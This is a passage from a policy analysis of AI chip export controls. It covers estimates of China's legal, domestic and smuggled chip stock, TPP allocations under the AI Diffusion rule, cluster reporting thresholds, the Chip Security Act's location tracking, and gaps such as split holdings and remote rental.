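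| H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

For 2024, Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is 24% higher than CNAS's by number of chips but 54% higher in H100-equivalents (H100e). CNAS assumed that about 67% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s and that most of the rest were A100s, while Epoch AI put the H100 and H200 share at about 83%.

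Epoch AI's interval is narrower partly because it averages the results of two methods. These methods are not fully independent. Some cases appear in both, and the seller-based method uses CNAS's assumptions, so both could be wrong in the same direction.

### The whole stock

The table combines ChinaTalk's estimates of legal imports and domestic chips with Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled ones, through roughly the end of 2025.

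| Source | Million H100e | 90% interval | Million A100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 | 1.5 |
| Chinese makers | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 | 2.9 |
| Smuggled | 0.66 | 0.29–1.6 | 2.1 |
| **Total** | **2.0** | | **6.4** |

Adding medians gives only a rough total when the ranges are this wide and uneven. The low ends add up to 1.2 million H100e and the high ends to 3.3 million, but the true total is unlikely to be at either extreme.

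The legal imports include about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed but would count as 1.8 million by memory bandwidth.

ChinaTalk's own total is higher, at 2.8 million H100e, although it uses a lower figure of 452,000 for smuggled chips. About 1 million H100e of that total is hardware outside China that Chinese companies can rent. This is the least certain part of the total, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

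The official total for December 2025 is 5.1 million A100e. This is more than the 4.3 million from legal imports and Chinese makers, but less than the 6.4 million that includes smuggled chips. Some operators may have reported their smuggled chips, since selling them is not illegal within China.

By September 2026, three-quarters of Huawei's estimated output for the year would add about 2.1 million A100e to the earlier estimate. The roughly 85,000 H200s that Nvidia's reported China sales could represent would add another 0.3 million, bringing the total to about 8.8 million, close to the official September figure of 8.3 million. The estimate leaves out other makers' 2026 output and any new smuggling, and it may include chips that had not yet been installed.

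## Limits and reporting rules for total computing power

Governments can limit the performance of each chip, and they can limit the quantity of chips by capping the combined total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips in a country, company or data centre. They can also require owners to report individual chips, which makes each one easier to trace.

### Country allocations in the AI Diffusion rule

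The AI Diffusion rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), limited the total TPP that most countries could import. It required a licence to export any chip in entry 3A090.a, or a computer containing one, to anywhere in the world. Exceptions and approvals depended on where the buyer was based:

- Companies based in 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, generally needed no licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
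- Buyers in China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries faced the same strict rules as before.
- For buyers everywhere else, including India, Brazil and Poland, officials would normally approve licences until the country reached its TPP allocation, and then refuse them.

Each country in the last group could have up to 790 million TPP through 2027, or as much as twice that if its government gave the United States security assurances.

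An owner could receive small orders without a licence, up to a total of 26.9 million TPP per calendar year from all exporters combined. The owner had to certify to each exporter that the order would not exceed this limit. Sales through distributors did not qualify for this exemption.

Data-centre operators that passed a security review had a separate allocation for each country where they operated. This allocation rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. Chips under it did not count towards the country's own allocation, and several such operators could be active in one country.

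Dividing each limit by a chip's TPP gives the number of those chips the limit allowed. For example, the country allocation allowed about 49,900 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,832).

| Limit | TPP (millions) | A100s | H100s | B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per owner per year | 26.9 | 5,390 | 1,700 | 448 |
| Country, through 2027 | 790 | 158,000 | 49,900 | 13,200 |
| Country with full security assurances | 1,580 | 317,000 | 99,800 | 26,300 |
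| Approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 127,000 | 40,000 | 10,600 |
| Approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 | 1,010,000 | 320,000 | 84,400 |

BIS seems to have started from round numbers of H100s, such as 1,700, 50,000 and 320,000. It based the company allocations on the cluster size needed to train the largest models, and set them about 12 months behind what it expected the most advanced models to need.

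Newer chips use up an allocation with fewer units. The B300 has 3.8 times the H100's TPP, so the yearly exemption covers only six GB300 racks of 72 GPUs each, and a country's allocation covers 182. A country that bought only B300s would also get about a third less 8-bit computing power than one that bought only H100s, because TPP counts the B300's fast 4-bit arithmetic. But the B300s would provide more capacity for running AI agents. On Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, 13,200 of them in 72-GPU racks match about 330,000 H100s, more than six times the number the allocation allowed.

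The rule was unclear about whether the country allocation reset each year. It described the allocation as a cumulative installed base for the whole period, but BIS planned to track it by adding up the TPP licensed to each country "in a given calendar year". If the count had restarted every January, a country could have received 2.37 billion TPP by the end of 2027.

### The rule's status after May 2025

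The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion rule, and told its staff not to enforce it. Exporters were due to start complying on 15 May. The department promised to issue a formal notice of rescission later.

Some of the rule's wording was still in the regulations more than a year later. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, a copy of the licence instructions last checked on 26 August 2026, instructs applicants to give the aggregate TPP of each item and to file a separate application for each country with a "per-country TPP allocation".

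This leftover text does not mean that officials were applying the allocations. In November 2026, BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to five more countries, which would have been unnecessary if the worldwide requirement had been in effect. Other rules still use summed TPP, including the 50% cap on shipments to China and the November restriction on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

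### Limits on a single cluster

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required companies to report large clusters to the government, including their location and total computing power. A cluster was large enough if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and together had a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for training AI.

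The order did not specify a bit width. The table shows how many chips reach 10<sup>20</sup> dense operations per second at each width.

| Chip | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 321,000 | 160,000 | 80,100 |
| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | – |
| B300 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 |

An owner of 10,000 B300s would have had to report them if 4-bit operations counted, but not if only 8-bit or 16-bit operations did. The words "for training" support leaving out 4-bit operations, which developers use mainly to run models. The order also did not specify whether sparse rates counted. Using them would, in most cases, halve the number of chips needed to reach the limit.

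In September 2024, BIS proposed a lasting version of the requirement. The proposal specified dense rates and raised the link-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, but still gave no bit width. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS finished the rule.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, sets a far lower limit of 16 H100-equivalents (H100e) for clusters outside monitored facilities. The draft counts each H100e as 15,824 TPP, so the limit is

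16 × 15,824 = 253,184 TPP,

which equals 50 A100s, 16 H100s or four B300s. At 16 bits, the executive order's threshold was about 6,300 times as high. The order was meant to identify a few very large sites, while the treaty is meant to prevent substantial AI training anywhere outside monitored facilities.

The draft also defines a cluster more broadly. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same job.

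### What the Chip Security Act would track

The Chip Security Act would help the US government locate exported chips, without limiting how many a buyer can own. The Senate bill, as published by govinfo, covers products including integrated circuits in entry 3A090 or the related paragraph 3A001.z. These include the H100 and the weaker L40 but not the H20, which is outside 3A090. Read literally, the bill also covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately, which is in 3A090.c but has no processor that could report its location.

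A June 2026 version of a bill before the US House of Representatives would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products exported from the United States or moved between or within foreign countries. The department could keep a record of each product's location and current user, and could require designers, sellers and others to supply the information. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, or to chips neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres. Since about 72% of the computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States, the record would leave out most of the world's stock.

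The mechanism could be an on-site inventory, a regular statement from a trusted company that it can account for its chips, or an electronic location check. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) describes an electronic check in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, making the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The check works only if the chip's identifying key stays secret, since another computer with the key could answer for it.

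The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing. The company did not respond to a request for comment.

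Rehman points out that the bill calls for "periodic" physical inspections, which need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date could hide evidence of smuggling before the inspectors arrive.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval of the act on 26 March. The vote was 42–0 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill in early December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Congress had not yet passed the bill, and its tracking provisions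 may differ from those in the June version.

### Notifications and registries

Grunewald and Fist propose that owners report sales and movements of advanced chips to BIS. The requirement would apply to anyone who moves or sells more than 100 items in entry 4A090 within three months, if the transaction involves a foreign place or company. The report would give each item's serial number, product name, new owner and new location. BIS would keep the information in a database.

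Entry 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain advanced chips, so an "item" could be a single board or a whole rack. One hundred servers with eight H100s each contain 800 GPUs and have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million. If a GB300 rack counts as one item, 100 racks contain 7,200 GPUs and have a combined TPP of 432 million, more than half a country's allocation under the Diffusion rule. Neither owner would have to report, because the requirement starts at 101 items. A reporting threshold in TPP would apply at the same total computing power however the chips are packaged.

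The proposed wording would also not cover servers that fall under the ".z" paragraphs instead of 4A090. BIS could fix this by listing those paragraphs, as it did in the Diffusion rule.

A registry could go further and give every state-of-the-art chip a unique digital ID, as one 2025 proposal for international AI regulation suggests. Neither this registry nor Grunewald and Fist's notification system appears to have become law.

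### Splitting holdings

Buyers can often avoid a per-owner limit by dividing purchases among several companies. Under the Diffusion rule, ten owners that used the full small-order exemption every year from 2025 to 2027 could together have imported 807 million TPP without a licence, which is more than a country's allocation. Exempt orders apparently did not count towards that allocation, since BIS planned to count only licensed shipments.

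A regulator can reduce this problem by counting related companies together. The Diffusion rule did this for one group of approved data-centre operators from allied countries by including chips owned by their parent companies and subsidiaries in their totals. Each of these operators could keep no more than 7% of its total in any one country outside the allied group. Counting related companies together would not stop unrelated companies from buying chips separately and pooling them.

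A company can also split a cluster between sites. Under the executive order, it could have stayed below the threshold with two data centres that each performed 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, even though their total exceeded it. The draft treaty's rule about chips that work on the same job would cover such a pair, but inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, which would be much harder to determine than a building's size or power use.

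### Chips below the per-chip threshold

The Diffusion rule counted only chips in 3A090.a and computers that contained them. When the rule was issued, a country could have imported a million H20s without using any of its allocation, even though their combined TPP of 2.37 billion was three times that allocation. Gaming cards that qualified for a licence exception would not have counted either.

A lower threshold would cover more of these chips, but also more ordinary computers. BIS instead used the Diffusion rule to require more information about some exports of weaker chips to China and other arms-embargoed countries. Exporters had to state whether the chips would join a cluster and, if so, the combined TPP of all the chips in the completed cluster. The draft treaty goes further by applying its limit to a cluster's total computing power, however weak each AI chip in it is.

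### Upgrades and retirements

Replacing old chips with the same number of new ones can take an owner over a TPP limit. Replacing 10,000 H100s with 10,000 B300s, for example, raises the total from 158 million to 600 million TPP. Regulators can allow for this by raising the limit on a schedule. The Diffusion rule's company allocations grew eightfold in two years, but the country allocation stayed fixed through 2027, and later limits were left to an annual review. Neither fixed limits nor scheduled increases account for better software.

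The Diffusion rule also let owners subtract chips that had failed or that they had lost, damaged, moved or sold. Subtracting broken chips is sensible, since nobody can use them, but it gives owners a reason to report working chips as broken. Resales are also a problem, because if one Indian company sold its chips to another, the chips would stop counting for the seller but would still be in India. A country total should subtract chips only if they leave the country or stop working.

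Serial numbers would make both problems easier to manage. Grunewald and Fist's form would record whether the owner had declared an item lost, so investigators could check whether it turned up elsewhere. In the June version of the Chip Security Act, a company that vouches for its chips would have to show that it controls their repair and disposal.

### Remote rental

A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without adding to China's total. Grunewald and Fist do not count a lease as a change of ownership, so their database would record such a rental only if the chips also moved or changed owner.

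Under the Diffusion rule, owners in allied countries had to certify that they would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train a closed AI model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more, unless BIS authorised it. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 2.9 million H100-days, or 32,500 H100s for 90 days. A customer could try to stay below the limit by renting from several providers, though training across their data centres would be slower.

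For some large data centres, the rule also required separate approval of the chips' owner and operator if they were different companies. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defence bill would go further by making the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. To enforce a limit on remote use, officials would need records from every provider of each customer's chip-hours, as well as a count of the hardware.

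### When to register individual chips

A register works better than a total for finding smuggled chips. One missing server with eight H100s has a TPP of about 127,000, or 0.016% of a country's allocation under the Diffusion rule. That is too little to notice in a national total, but a register would show which server had disappeared and who last owned it. Officials can also track resales and retirements better with a register, because they can follow each chip from owner to owner.

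Officials can also calculate a total on any measure from a register that lists each chip's model. If they later decided to count memory bandwidth instead of TPP, they could do so without asking owners for new information.

An operator's declared total may be enough for a limit on the size of one data centre, since inspectors can compare it with the site's power supply and cooling equipment. Registering every chip would add little unless chips moved in and out often.

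A new register would be incomplete because the owners of many existing AI chips are unknown. Officials could start with newly made chips and add older ones when owners sell them or bring them in for repair. They would also have to decide whether to register packages, boards or servers. A server's serial number is easy to check, but an owner could remove the GPUs and leave the registered server in place.
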